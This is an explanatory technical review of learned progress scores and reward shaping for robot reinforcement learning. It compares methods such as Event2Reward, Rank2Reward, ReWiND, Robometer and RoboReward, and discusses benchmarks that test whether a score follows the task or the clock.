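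Discounting causes a subtler difficulty. Müller and Kudenko show that an improvement of δ earns a negative shaping reward if

δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

With γ = 0.99, a robot that makes steady progress through a 200-step task raises its score by 0.005 per step. From about halfway on, this gain is smaller than the loss from discounting, so the robot receives a small penalty for each correct movement. At a score of 0.8, the penalty is 0.003. The penalty for standing still is 0.008, so moving correctly still earns the better reward, but the agent has to try both to learn this. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces these penalties.

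The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) emphasises in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Müller and Kudenko report that the guarantee extends to potentials that change over time. The simplest approach is to freeze the progress model before the policy starts to learn.

### Progress as a potential

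Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, follow the theorem almost to the letter. Their reward is

r = success + γp(next frame) − p(current frame)

where success is 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise, and p is a progress score between 0 and 1 from a frozen VLM. They set p to 0 for the next frame whenever an episode ends, including at the time limit. The range of the score suits the reward well. On the last step the robot gains 1 and loses p, so the step that completes the task never has a negative reward. If the shaping term were twice as large, finishing from 0.75 would score −0.5 on that step, although the total would still favour it.

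The score comes from two kinds of label. Elapsed time in smooth successful attempts sets the scale. In imperfect attempts, annotators mark events such as a dropped cup, and the model learns to score frames after such an event lower than frames before it. For each task, a person took about a minute to mark five imperfect attempts.

Nie and colleagues tested the reward on 40 simulated manipulation tasks, in four groups, from the LIBERO benchmark. The policy learned small corrections to the actions of a pretrained robot model. Episodes ended on success or after 220 to 520 steps, so using the raw score as the reward would encourage the policy to delay success. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, over five runs per task. Robo-Dopamine and Robometer are other progress models, used in the same shaping formula.

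| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal only | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 |
| With Robo-Dopamine | 36.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 31.7 |
| With Robometer | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| With Event2Reward | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 |

In theory, all four rewards have the same best policy, so the rows differ in how far learning got within a fixed number of steps. Event2Reward helped in every group. Robometer helped a lot in two groups, but on the Goal tasks it left the policy ten points worse off than no shaping. Event2Reward's developers ran the comparison, so the ranking of the three models deserves some caution, but the Robometer result reasonably illustrates how shaping can hold back learning by steering the policy the wrong way early on.

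A smaller experiment on four of the tasks shows how much the scale of a potential matters. Nie and colleagues took a model trained on elapsed time and trained it further with different labels.

| Labels in continued training | Drops in progress that the model recognised | Average range of scores within an attempt | Final success of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 42% | 0.59 | 46% |
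| Marked events | 59% | 0.002 | 18% |
| Both | 54% | 0.51 | 75% |

The model trained only on events was best at recognising lost progress, but its scores all fell between about 0.001 and 0.005. Next to a success reward of 1, a shaping term that small has almost no effect. Policies trained with it reached 18%, compared with 27% for those trained on the success signal alone, a difference well within the variation between runs. Frame ranking also leaves the scale of its scores undetermined, so a designer who wants to use such a score as a potential has to set the scale some other way.

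Nie and colleagues trained each policy on real robot arms for 30 minutes, including resets, with a person judging success. Average success on three insertion tasks, such as seating a memory module, was 60% with shaping and 23% without. On three tasks that involved moving objects or pressing buttons, it was 90% with shaping and 67% without. Each figure comes from three training runs per task.

### Rewards that resemble shaping

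*TimeRewarder* presents its step-by-step distance reward as closely related to potential-based shaping. It adds a success bonus of ten times the largest distance reward in the first 100 attempts, and the results do not depend much on the bonus's exact size.

The distance reward is not exactly a shaping term, for two reasons. The first is the missing discount factor. If the prediction were a perfect difference of potentials, the robot would earn

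Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is a proper shaping term. The rest is 1% of the score, because TimeRewarder's agents discount at 0.99. It still rewards waiting, but at a score of 0.75 it adds only 0.0075 per step, too little to matter next to a success bonus of ordinary size.

The other reason is that the network's output may not be a difference between two frames' values. If it were, the outputs for A to B and B to C would always add up to the output for A to C. TimeRewarder's training labels add up this way because they are differences between positions in a video. But the network combines the features of both frames, and its design doesn't force its predictions to add up. If its output were 0.02 for a small push and −0.01 for the reverse movement, a robot could earn 0.01 each time it rocked the drawer back and forth. Training on reversed pairs makes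 such errors less likely on frames like those in the videos, but cannot rule them out elsewhere.

A reward that is exactly the difference between two scores is easy to build. TimeRewarder's single-frame variant used the change in score as the reward, but it did worse than the pairwise version. The paper attributes this to the variant's limited ability to express temporal relations. Noise may also contribute, since a 0.01 change in score is hard to detect by subtracting two predictions that are each off by several times that amount. In this case, a more accurate reward without the guarantee worked better than a less accurate one with most of it. A designer who wants both accuracy and the guarantee can fade out the learned reward by the end of training, leaving only the task reward, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes.

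Rank2Reward makes no attempt at a difference. In full, the reward that Yang and colleagues use is

r = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))]

Here D(s) is the discriminator's probability that s comes from an expert, and α is a weight. Since p is never above 1, the first term is never positive, and a robot that waits short of the goal receives a small penalty at each step. This penalty shrinks quickly as the robot nears the goal. With utilities of 0, 3 and 6 for the closed drawer, the grip and the open drawer, the logarithms are −0.69, −0.05 and −0.002. Gripping the handle therefore improves the reward by 0.64 per step, while opening the drawer adds only a further 0.05.

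The discriminator term discourages waiting more strongly. With an ideal discriminator, the expression in square brackets equals the logarithm of how often the expert visits a state divided by how often the policy does. In the four-step example, the expert spends a quarter of its time at 0.75 and the waiting robot spends 90% of its time there, so the term is log(0.25/0.9), or −1.3 per step. But the term is positive in states that the expert visits more often than the policy does, so the total can have either sign, and whether the robot gains from a longer episode changes as the discriminator learns.

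### Correlation as a reward

Scale doesn't matter in Rank-Then-Act, because its correlation reward, given once every 15 steps, depends only on the order of the frames. Maksyuta and colleagues break ties at random, so identical frames have an average correlation of 0 and a policy that stands still receives no reward on average.

Because the score ignores scale, slow progress can earn as much as fast progress. A window in which the drawer opens by three centimetres and one in which it opens completely both score 1 if the scorer gets the order right. If the episode ends on success, a run that finishes in 15 steps collects one such reward, while an equally orderly run of 60 steps can collect four. In principle this is another form of the waiting problem, except that the policy gains reward by moving slowly rather than by standing still.

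A single reward at the end of the episode removes that incentive. When Maksyuta and colleagues tried this on Catrap, the results depended on the policy. With a small neural network, success rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on level 2 and from 0.27 to 1.00 on level 4. With the VLM policy used in their main experiments, success fell from 1.00 to 0.33 on level 2 and from 0.60 to 0 on level 4, presumably because the reward came too rarely to learn from.

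The length of the window matters too. Maksyuta and colleagues joined forward and reversed pieces of expert videos. In one, a door moved back and forth before finally opening. With one-second windows, the total reward kept rising throughout the back-and-forth part. The scorer treats the first frame of each window as the starting point, so a smoothly closing door may look as orderly as an opening one. With windows of three to five seconds, the total levelled off or fell, as it should, and with longer windows the reward was close to 0. A difference of potentials doesn't need this tuning, because movements that cancel out add nothing to the total reward at any timescale.

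Continuing an episode after success also has the opposite of its usual effect here. In one set of experiments, the reward dipped when the agent finished a level before using all its steps, because the remaining frames showed no progress to put in order.

### Dividing the work between the two signals

Rank2Reward and Rank-Then-Act can train a policy without a success signal because they do not satisfy the shaping theorem. Their learned rewards have to define the goal as well as reward progress towards it. This works when orderly, expert-like change leads to success, but may fail when it does not. In Maksyuta and colleagues' best runs, the correlation between the total reward and the agent's success was 0.87 on level 4 of Catrap and 0.13 on Kirby. They also found that some failed attempts on Meta-World received high scores.

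Without the success signal, TimeRewarder's agents learned to carry out part of each task but never completed one. The reward from frame order guided them towards the goal but gave them too little incentive to take the last step.

Potential-based shaping uses frame order to guide the search and the success signal to define what counts as done, and each signal suits its role. Errors in the frame-order signal slow learning without changing which policy is best, but shaping cannot correct errors in the success signal. If a success classifier accepts a drawer that is open by 30 centimetres when the designer wanted 36, the best policy opens it by 30.

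## States and failures the demonstrations never show

A progress score learned from expert video is least reliable in states the expert never visited, and a robot in training spends much of its time there. Frame ranking only compares expert frames with each other. The trained network still outputs a score for any other image, but nothing in its training determines what that score should be. If every drawer video ends with the arm drawn back from the cabinet after pulling the drawer open, a network could rank all the frames correctly by how far back the arm is. It would then give a high score to an arm that drew back without touching the handle.

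Yang and colleagues mapped this effect in a maze with two walls. They trained Rank2Reward's progress score on 20 demonstrations of the route from the top left corner to the bottom right. The network's only input was the agent's position, so they could plot the score at every point. The score was also high in regions that no demonstration entered, and an agent that always moved towards higher scores would not necessarily reach the goal.

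Rank2Reward addresses the states missing from the demonstrations by keeping the policy close to those the expert visited. Other methods create artificial failures from successful videos or train on recordings of real failures.

### Staying near the expert

Let q(s) be the share of its time that the policy spends in state s, and e(s) the expert's share. Yang and colleagues begin with a policy that seeks states with a high log-probability of progress, which means maximising

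Σ q(s) · log p(s)

They then subtract a penalty for differing from the expert:

Σ q(s) · log p(s) − α · Σ q(s) · log[q(s)/e(s)]

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 0 when the policy and the expert divide their time identically, and it has no upper limit if the policy spends time where the expert almost never goes. The weight α sets how much this matters. Both sums are averages over the policy's states, so they combine into one:

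Σ q(s) · {log p(s) + α · log[e(s)/q(s)]}

The part in braces gives each state a number, so it can serve as a reward. The difficulty is that nobody knows e(s) or q(s) when the states are camera images. A discriminator gets round this by estimating their ratio directly. If it trains on equal numbers of expert and policy frames, its best output for state s is the fraction of such frames that came from the expert:

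D(s) = e(s)/(e(s) + q(s))

Dividing D by 1 − D leaves e(s)/q(s). Substituting this into the reward gives the formula from the previous section:

r = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))]

Suppose the expert spends 1% of its time in some state, and the policy spends 20% of its time there because the progress score is falsely high. The ideal D is then 0.05, and the term in brackets is −3.0. If p is 0.5 in the first frame of a video, a false score can raise log p by at most 0.69 above its value in that frame. With α = 1, the penalty is much larger than this gain.

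The objective also shows what the policy is aiming for. If it could divide its time freely between states, the best choice would be

q(s) ∝ e(s) · p(s)^(1/α)

This is the expert's distribution with more weight on later frames. If the expert spends equal time with the drawer closed, gripped and open, and these states have utilities of 0, 3 and 6, the ideal shares with α = 1 are 20%, 39% and 41%.

The ranking network trains first, on the expert videos alone, and then stays fixed. As the robot practises, its frames go into a memory. At intervals, the discriminator trains on a batch of expert frames and a batch of negatives from this memory, as in VICE, and the policy trains on the combined reward. The memory includes frames from earlier versions of the policy, so the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of past behaviour, which departs slightly from the derivation. In the maze, the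 discriminator at first favoured the whole right half. By the end of training it had separated the expert's route from the rest, and the combined reward was sensible across the whole map.

### How well Rank2Reward works

Yang and colleagues tested Rank2Reward on eight Meta-World tasks. They trained each policy on images for 1.5 million steps, with three runs per task, and measured its return under the benchmark's hand-written reward. Rank2Reward scored clearly higher than the alternatives on hammering, opening a drawer, pressing a button and assembly. It roughly matched the best alternative on reaching and closing a door. On pushing and opening a door, it scored noticeably lower than ROT, a method that rewards a policy for matching the demonstrations' trajectories.

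The comparison tested each half of the reward separately. The full reward clearly beat the ranking score alone on the first four tasks. The discriminator term alone is the reward used by a method called AIRL. AIRL did about as well as the full method on reaching, pushing and opening a door, so frame order seems to have added little on those tasks.

The real-robot experiments compared Rank2Reward only with GAIL. They used an arm with five joints, and the harder tasks took less than two hours of practice.

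| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance from the goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing | Final distance from the goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Pushing past an obstacle | Steps needed to learn | 4,391 | Failed |
| Opening a drawer | Steps needed to learn | 6,079 | Failed |
| Sweeping | Objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | Steps needed to learn | 79 | Failed |

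The figure for drawing is surprisingly low, and the paper doesn't explain why. It gives one number per task with no measure of spread, so the small difference in reaching means little. The differences in the last four rows are much harder to attribute to chance.

Staying near the expert causes several problems. The discriminator and the policy keep changing in response to each other, and Yang and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping this process stable as a limitation of the method. The discriminator is also sensitive to the background. If someone moves a lamp after filming the demonstrations, the discriminator can recognize the robot's frames by their lighting and give them all low scores, whatever the robot does. A human hand in the demonstrations would cause the same problem, since the robot's frames show a gripper.

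For human video, Yang and colleagues therefore changed the discriminator to classify whether a frame and a goal image came from the same clip. They trained this version of Rank2Reward on 20,000 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person video, using the last frame of each clip as its goal. On four clips picked at random, the reward rose when the clip was paired with its own goal, but did not rise consistently when the goal came from another clip. They did not train a robot with this reward.

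The method also penalises useful states that the demonstrations never show, because the formula for the ideal shares sets q(s) to 0 wherever e(s) is 0. If every demonstrator pulls the drawer by its handle, the method penalises a robot for hooking a finger over the top edge, even if this works better. A smaller α weakens this penalty but also weakens the protection against false scores, because the discriminator cannot distinguish new solutions from new mistakes.

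Despite these drawbacks, Rank2Reward needs only unlabelled expert video and unlabelled data from the robot's own practice.

### Making failures out of successes

Another option is to train the progress score itself to fall when an attempt goes wrong. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this by playing successful videos backwards from a random point. Its model receives an instruction and all the frames so far, and predicts the fraction of the task completed. For example, training might play a 100-frame video of a drawer task forwards to frame 60 and then backwards to frame 40, discarding the rest. The labels rise from 0.01 to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. If the video reverses just after a robot has grasped a cup, the result looks roughly like the robot losing its grip.

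Each frame keeps its label from the original video, so frame 50 has the label 0.50 whether it appears in the forward or the rewound part. Rewinding therefore wouldn't help a model that takes one frame at a time, but it helps a model that takes a sequence, which could otherwise predict progress by counting frames. TimeRewarder's reversed pairs serve a similar purpose for a model that compares two frames.

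ReWiND also pairs videos with instructions for other tasks and trains the model to output 0 for every frame. For example, a video of a drawer opening should get zero reward if the instruction was to close a door.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 17 Meta-World tasks that it had not trained on. For each task, they collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by a learning policy, and checked whether the model's average scores put the three groups in the right order. The table compares these results with the model's agreement with frame order in successful demonstrations, both measured as Spearman correlations. Video-Language Critic, another model that takes instructions, learns mainly by ranking later frames above earlier ones.

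| Model | Frame order in successful videos | Order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| ReWiND without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ReWiND with every frame's position marked | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Video-Language Critic ordered the frames of successful videos fairly well but ranked attempts slightly worse than chance. This is fairly direct evidence that a ranking learned from expert frames may not extend to failures. However, ReWiND's developers ran the comparison, and they gave both models only five demonstrations for each of 20 training tasks. ReWiND also learned from about 356,000 recordings in Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of robot data, but without them its score for ranking attempts fell only to 0.76.

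ReWiND's reward also improved policies. On eight new Meta-World tasks, policies reached a typical success rate of 79% after 100,000 steps, compared with about 40% with Video-Language Critic. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. In these experiments, ReWiND needed a person to signal success. The robot's reward was the raw progress score plus a bonus for success. Because attempts ended when the task was done, the bonus also had to exceed the progress reward the robot could collect by delaying completion.

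RoboReward uses two other kinds of artificial failure. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a VLM to grade whole attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Open X-Embodiment contains almost nothing but successes, so they made lower-graded examples in two ways:

- They cut successful videos short and kept the instruction. A drawer video that stops at the grip might earn a 2. This teaches the model that an orderly start is not a finished task.
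- They kept the video and changed the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the same video is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". This teaches the model to check what the task was.

Language models and VLMs wrote the new instructions, graded the examples and discarded doubtful ones. The training set of 45,072 examples also included real attempts from RoboArena, where people at several sites run robot policies and score the results. Lee and colleagues then trained their smaller model without the artificial failures. The table shows that model's average error in grade points.

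| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose model needs artificial failures because RoboArena covers only one type of robot. The first column is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Much of the benchmark outside RoboArena consists of successful videos altered in the same two ways, with grades checked by people, so the full model had been trained on the same kinds of example. On real attempts, the artificial failures made almost no difference, at least for a model already trained on real failures from the same type of robot.

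The larger RoboReward model was still useful as a reward on a real arm. Training with it raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer, with 20 trials for each. Training with a person's yes-or-no judgement raised success to 75% and 90%, respectively. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that a learned progress grade trained policies nearly as fast as the true success signal, but a learned yes-or-no judgement trained them much more slowly.

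### Why a dropped cup is not a reversed video

Rewinding, shortening and changing the instruction all give new labels to old images. They add no image that the expert's camera did not record.

A reversed video of a robot picking up a cup shows the gripper lowering the cup to the table, opening and moving away. When a robot drops a cup, the gripper stays in the air while the cup falls, lands on its side and perhaps rolls off the table. The successful video contains no frame of an empty gripper above an overturned cup, whichever way it is played. Spilled nuts and torn napkins are also missing, because a clean demonstration never shows such damage.

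The demonstrations also don't show how the robot responds to its own mistakes. A policy might close its gripper without catching the spoon, move to the plate anyway and open the gripper there. Each movement resembles part of a successful attempt, even though the spoon is still on the table.

Rewinding can also produce impossible events, such as water flowing back into a jug. Zhang and colleagues argue that these are harmless because the robot will never encounter them. That seems right, but the failures that rewinding never produces matter more, because the robot will encounter those. Liang and colleagues make the same point about success judgements in their survey, where they note that a model can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover.

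### The case for recording bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robotics researchers should collect and publish failed, clumsy and even dangerous robot behaviour. They tested the reward models ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine on RoboArena attempts. For pairs of attempts at the same task, they checked whether each model preferred the attempt that a person had scored higher, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. The models matched people's preferences on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools.

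Typical errors involved attempts that made visible progress while doing something wrong. In one video, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In another, ReWiND and GVL kept raising their scores while nuts spilled outside the plate.

Tian and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of failure data. The drop in accuracy does not establish this, since tool use may be harder to judge for other reasons. They also summed each model's scores over an attempt, which can favour longer attempts. Their second experiment is more direct. They gave GVL examples of failure at each task, in three increasingly detailed forms, before asking it to score new attempts:

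- Written descriptions of common failures made little difference.
- Adding videos of those failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but did not help with tool use.
- Adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

The moment-by-moment scores came from GVL itself, not from people. Tian and colleagues had it score each pair of attempts ten times, kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference, and trained it on those scores.

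Tian and colleagues also respond to several objections. One is that VLMs have already been trained on plenty of accidents from the internet. Their reply is that such data rarely shows robots, or how much a person would mind a particular mistake. Another objection is that more video won't help because cameras miss force and touch. But people could judge these attempts from the same video, so missing senses cannot explain all of the errors. A third is that a model could report when it is uncertain, which would take less work than collecting failures. Their reply is that nobody can measure how often a model mistakes a failure for a success without some failures to test it on. This last reply seems the strongest, and it applies even to a designer who trains only on successes.

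Much of the data would be easy to collect, because robots often fail during ordinary development. Tian and colleagues mainly want laboratories to stop discarding recordings of these failures.

### Training on a million attempts

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failed attempts. Failures are hard to use because nobody knows what progress label to give each frame. Progress in an expert video can be labeled as rising from 0 to 1, but in a failed attempt it might reach 0.6, fall to 0.2 and recover to 0.4. Robometer avoids the problem by comparing whole clips, as T-REX does.

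The model is a VLM with three outputs, which train together.

| Output | Labels |
|---|---|
| Progress at each frame | The elapsed fraction in expert videos; falling values in rewound ones; 0 if the instruction is for another task |
| Success at each frame | 1 for the last frame of an expert video, 0 for earlier frames |
| The better of two clips | Expert over failure; matching instruction over mismatched; forward over rewound |

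Each clip has eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a sign of quality. Comparing an expert demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task requires only knowing that the attempt failed.

Unlike in T-REX, a separate output makes the comparison, so the comparison affects the progress scores only through the layers the outputs share. Liang and colleagues tested whether this indirect influence was enough by adding the comparisons and then the failures. The table shows results on their own test set of 976 recordings from robots and people, in scenes not in the training data. Kendall's τ measures how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

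| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Kendall's τ | Average score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column hardly changes, while the other two improve a lot. Over half of the improvement came from comparisons with artificial negatives, which use no recorded failures. Adding real failures improved the results further. A smaller simulated experiment showed the same pattern, with τ rising from 0.63 to 0.74 and then 0.92. There, adding 1,929 failures to 1,709 successes also more than doubled the training data, which may account for part of the gain.

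In one example, a robot dropped a marker while carrying it to a pen holder. Robometer's progress score fell sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stayed high.

Liang and colleagues also trained a real robot with Robometer, using its success output to end each attempt. People only had to reset the scene. The success rate on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% using RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer's developers ran this comparison, and they acknowledge that their data still lacks many rare or subtle failures.

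Robometer needs an instruction for every recording and some record of which attempts failed, so it depends on much more than unlabelled expert video. Liang and colleagues also sampled ten recordings from each source to find where the task actually ended, because operators often kept filming after finishing.

### More careful labels

Successful recordings also contain mistakes, which the retry method of Qin and colleagues uses by ranking frames around the marked start of each correction. That moment is easier for a person to identify than the one when things began to go wrong. The loss is the one for frame ranking, with a weight w and a constant T added:

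L = −w · log σ((V₊ − V₋)/T)

where V₊ is the score of the frame that should be higher, V₋ is the score of the other, and T controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The weight w shrinks with the distance between the better frame and the mark, because a frame several seconds away may belong to a different part of the task.

When a policy copies demonstrations weighted by this score, the weight of each stretch depends on how much the score rises. An average rise gives a weight of 0.5, and the weight reaches 0 at two standard deviations below average and 1 at two above. Stretches that people had marked as bad actions received an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 under a conventional progress model. The lower weight probably explains why the resulting policies were better. Qin and colleagues did not test the score as a reward for a robot learning by practice.

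Training used only thirty annotated recordings per task, but it started from Robometer's network, which had already been trained on a million trajectories. It also needed a success or failure label for every recording. The method treats every correction as an improvement, so a failed correction would receive the wrong labels.

*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces elapsed time altogether. AI models wrote a scoring guide for each task and used it to label progress throughout 16,321 successful, mediocre and failed attempts. The resulting model also receives a few frames from one demonstration, each with a progress value, to set the scale. The smaller version of Yuheng uses the same underlying VLM as Robometer and had far less training data, but it beat Robometer on Liu and colleagues' own benchmark. Using these labels instead of elapsed time roughly halved the error per frame.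 The benchmark may favour Yuheng because the same team defined progress for both, but the result suggests that a small set of carefully labelled failures can be more useful than a very large set of crude labels.

### Which failures to collect

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compares four ways of getting failures for a new task. The slowest is for a person to guide the robot's arm through a mistake, reset the scene and replay the movement for the camera. Letting an existing policy try the task takes about half as long per attempt, but nobody controls how it fails. A person can also act out failures by hand without a robot, or build a copy of the scene in a simulator, which then generates and labels failures automatically.

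They used each source to adapt Robometer, with five attempts per task for the guided arm and ten for the others, and then trained a robot with each version. The reward combined the model's progress score with a person's judgement of success. The robot's average success rate at removing a lid, pouring and stacking cups was 40% with the original Robometer and 60% to 73% with the adapted versions. The guided arm gave the best result, but each average comes from only 60 trials, so the differences between the sources could easily be due to chance.

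The improvement over the original model is more convincing, but its cause is less clear. All the adapted versions were also trained on successful demonstrations of the same tasks, and the robot experiments did not include a version adapted on those alone. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the scene. If most of it comes from the failures, they need not come from a robot, since human hands and simulated arms both produced useful ones despite looking quite different from the robot in training.

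## Whether a progress score follows the task or the clock

Suppose a wall clock is visible behind the cabinet in every drawer video. A network trained by frame ranking could learn to read the clock and ignore the drawer. It would correctly order the frames of any video that showed the clock, including videos it had never seen. It would fit the training labels better than a network that tracked the drawer, because the clock keeps moving forward when a demonstrator loses the handle and the drawer slides shut. But its score would be useless as a reward, because it would rise just as fast for a robot that stood still.

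Even without a visible clock, videos contain signs of elapsed time, such as a moving shadow or the number of frames so far. A progress score can depend on both these signs and the task, which makes its reliance on elapsed time hard to notice.

### Why a clock passes the usual test

The most common test of a progress score is value-order correlation (VOC), which Ma and colleagues named and used for GVL. It is the rank correlation between a model's scores for the frames of a successful video and the frames' true order. Most researchers use Spearman's formula, though *OpenGVL* (2025) also allows Kendall's. A network whose score simply rises with elapsed time has a VOC of 1, the highest possible value.

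Earlier work on large value models relied on looking at a few videos to see whether the scores rose smoothly. Ma and colleagues' metric, VOC, allows a similar check on thousands of videos, without labels and without training a policy. The true value rises during a competent demonstration, so a good model should have a high VOC, but a high VOC doesn't guarantee that a model is good.

If the demonstration contains a mistake, a score that rises with time can get a higher VOC than a perfect model. Suppose the drawer is open 0, 20, 35, 5, 25 and 40 centimetres in six successive frames, because the handle slipped after the third. A model that measured the opening exactly would have a VOC of 0.71, while a score that rose with each frame would have 1.

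GVL shuffles the frames, which hides each frame's position in the video but not a clock visible in the picture. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second check, which plays the video backwards and tests whether the scores reverse too. This check catches scores based on frame count but misses scores based on the clock, because the clock also runs backwards in the reversed video. Detecting clock-based scores requires videos in which time passes but the task does not progress.

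### A benchmark in which robots lose credit

Liang and colleagues built such a test, RRM-Bench-1K, for their survey of robot reward models. Published in November 2026, it contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots in closed loop, continually reacting to what the cameras showed, so the failures are natural. The number of separate attempts is much smaller than the number of videos because many attempts appear several times, from up to three cameras or with a narrower instruction.

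Annotators divided each task into conditions and marked when the robot met a condition, failed to meet it or stopped meeting it. A program turned these marks into a score over time. The robot loses credit for an object that has to stay in place if it moves the object again, but it keeps credit for a required action once it has performed it. In one video, the score drops to 0 when a robot putting books back on a shelf knocks the whole shelf over. The score falls at least once in over half of the attempts.

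The benchmark concentrates on four situations in which the usual signs of progress are misleading or missing.

| Contrast | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot makes a watering motion, but the plant gets no water | A lower score than for an attempt that waters the plant |
| Broken constraint | The robot releases a product into the wrong basket | A lower score than for the right basket |
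| Lost achievement | The robot knocks over the shelf it has just filled | A fall in the score at that moment |
| Hidden view | The robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, but the wrist camera shows only the drawer's front | A report that the view is insufficient, or less certainty |

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised robot reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs and one model that chooses between fixed answers. Their main test covers only whether progress is rising or falling. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), whose benchmark they followed, explains that different tasks share no scale on which an annotator could assign exact percentages, but that the direction of a change is easier to see.

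The test compares the labels at points one second apart and keeps the 17,381 steps on which the label changed. It rose on about 90% of them, so an evaluator that always answered "rising" would be right 90% of the time without detecting a single failure. Liang and colleagues therefore report results on the 1,702 falls separately. Precision is the share of predicted falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted. The F1 score combines the two:

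F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The best result came from GPT-6.1 Sol, a VLM from OpenAI, when given each whole video in order. Of the falls it predicted, 74% were real, but it detected only 24% of the real ones. Its F1, which is high only if both percentages are high, was 0.366.

| Evaluator | VOC | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, without the video | 1.000 | None predicted | 0 | 0 |
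| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| Robo-Dopamine (smallest version) | 0.324 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.202 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.929 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |

Elapsed time alone had a higher VOC than every evaluator. In 52 of the 153 pairs of specialised models, the model with the higher VOC had the lower F1 on falls, so choosing between two of them by VOC gives the worse detector of falls about a third of the time.

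RoboReward's F1 of 0.072 reflects its coarse scale as well as a failure to detect setbacks. The model has only five grades, and here it graded successively longer parts of each video. Its output stayed the same on 73% of the steps, and the test counts an unchanged score as a miss.

The test is also somewhat harsh on all evaluators. About half of the falls in the program's score occur when the robot fails at one part of a task and the program removes the temporary credit it gave during the attempt. An evaluator that gave no credit for trying would miss these falls, arguably without making a mistake.

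Liang and colleagues made a more direct comparison using the 131 attempts in which the label fell at some point or ended short of completion. They checked whether each evaluator's scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time or with the label. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the correlation with time was stronger on most of these attempts. It was stronger on 75% of them for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The differences were small, however, with a median of at most 0.05 for every evaluator. Most of these models clearly do more than track elapsed time, but their scores correlate with it about as well as with the label.

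### Which failures the evaluators notice

Liang and colleagues compared each evaluator's recall for each cause with how often it predicted a fall in progress overall, because an evaluator that predicts many falls will catch some of any kind by chance. The VLMs detected dropped objects and failed releases, with recall 10 to 36 percentage points above their overall rate. For objects put in the wrong place, the difference was at most 4 points. Unlike a dropped object, a wrong placement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks it against the instruction. In the basket video, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to the maximum.

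Robometer caught 55% of the falls in which an achievement was lost, 40 points above its overall rate, while RoboReward caught none. The figures are rough because all 66 of these falls come from seven attempts.

For motion without effect and broken constraints, Liang and colleagues also counted how many of 34 failed attempts received a final score at least as high as that of a typical completed attempt at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 9% for Robometer and 50% for VLAC-Cut. VLAC-Cut had the best F1 of the specialised models on falls from a single camera, so a model that detects setbacks well as they happen can evidently still give high final scores to failed attempts.

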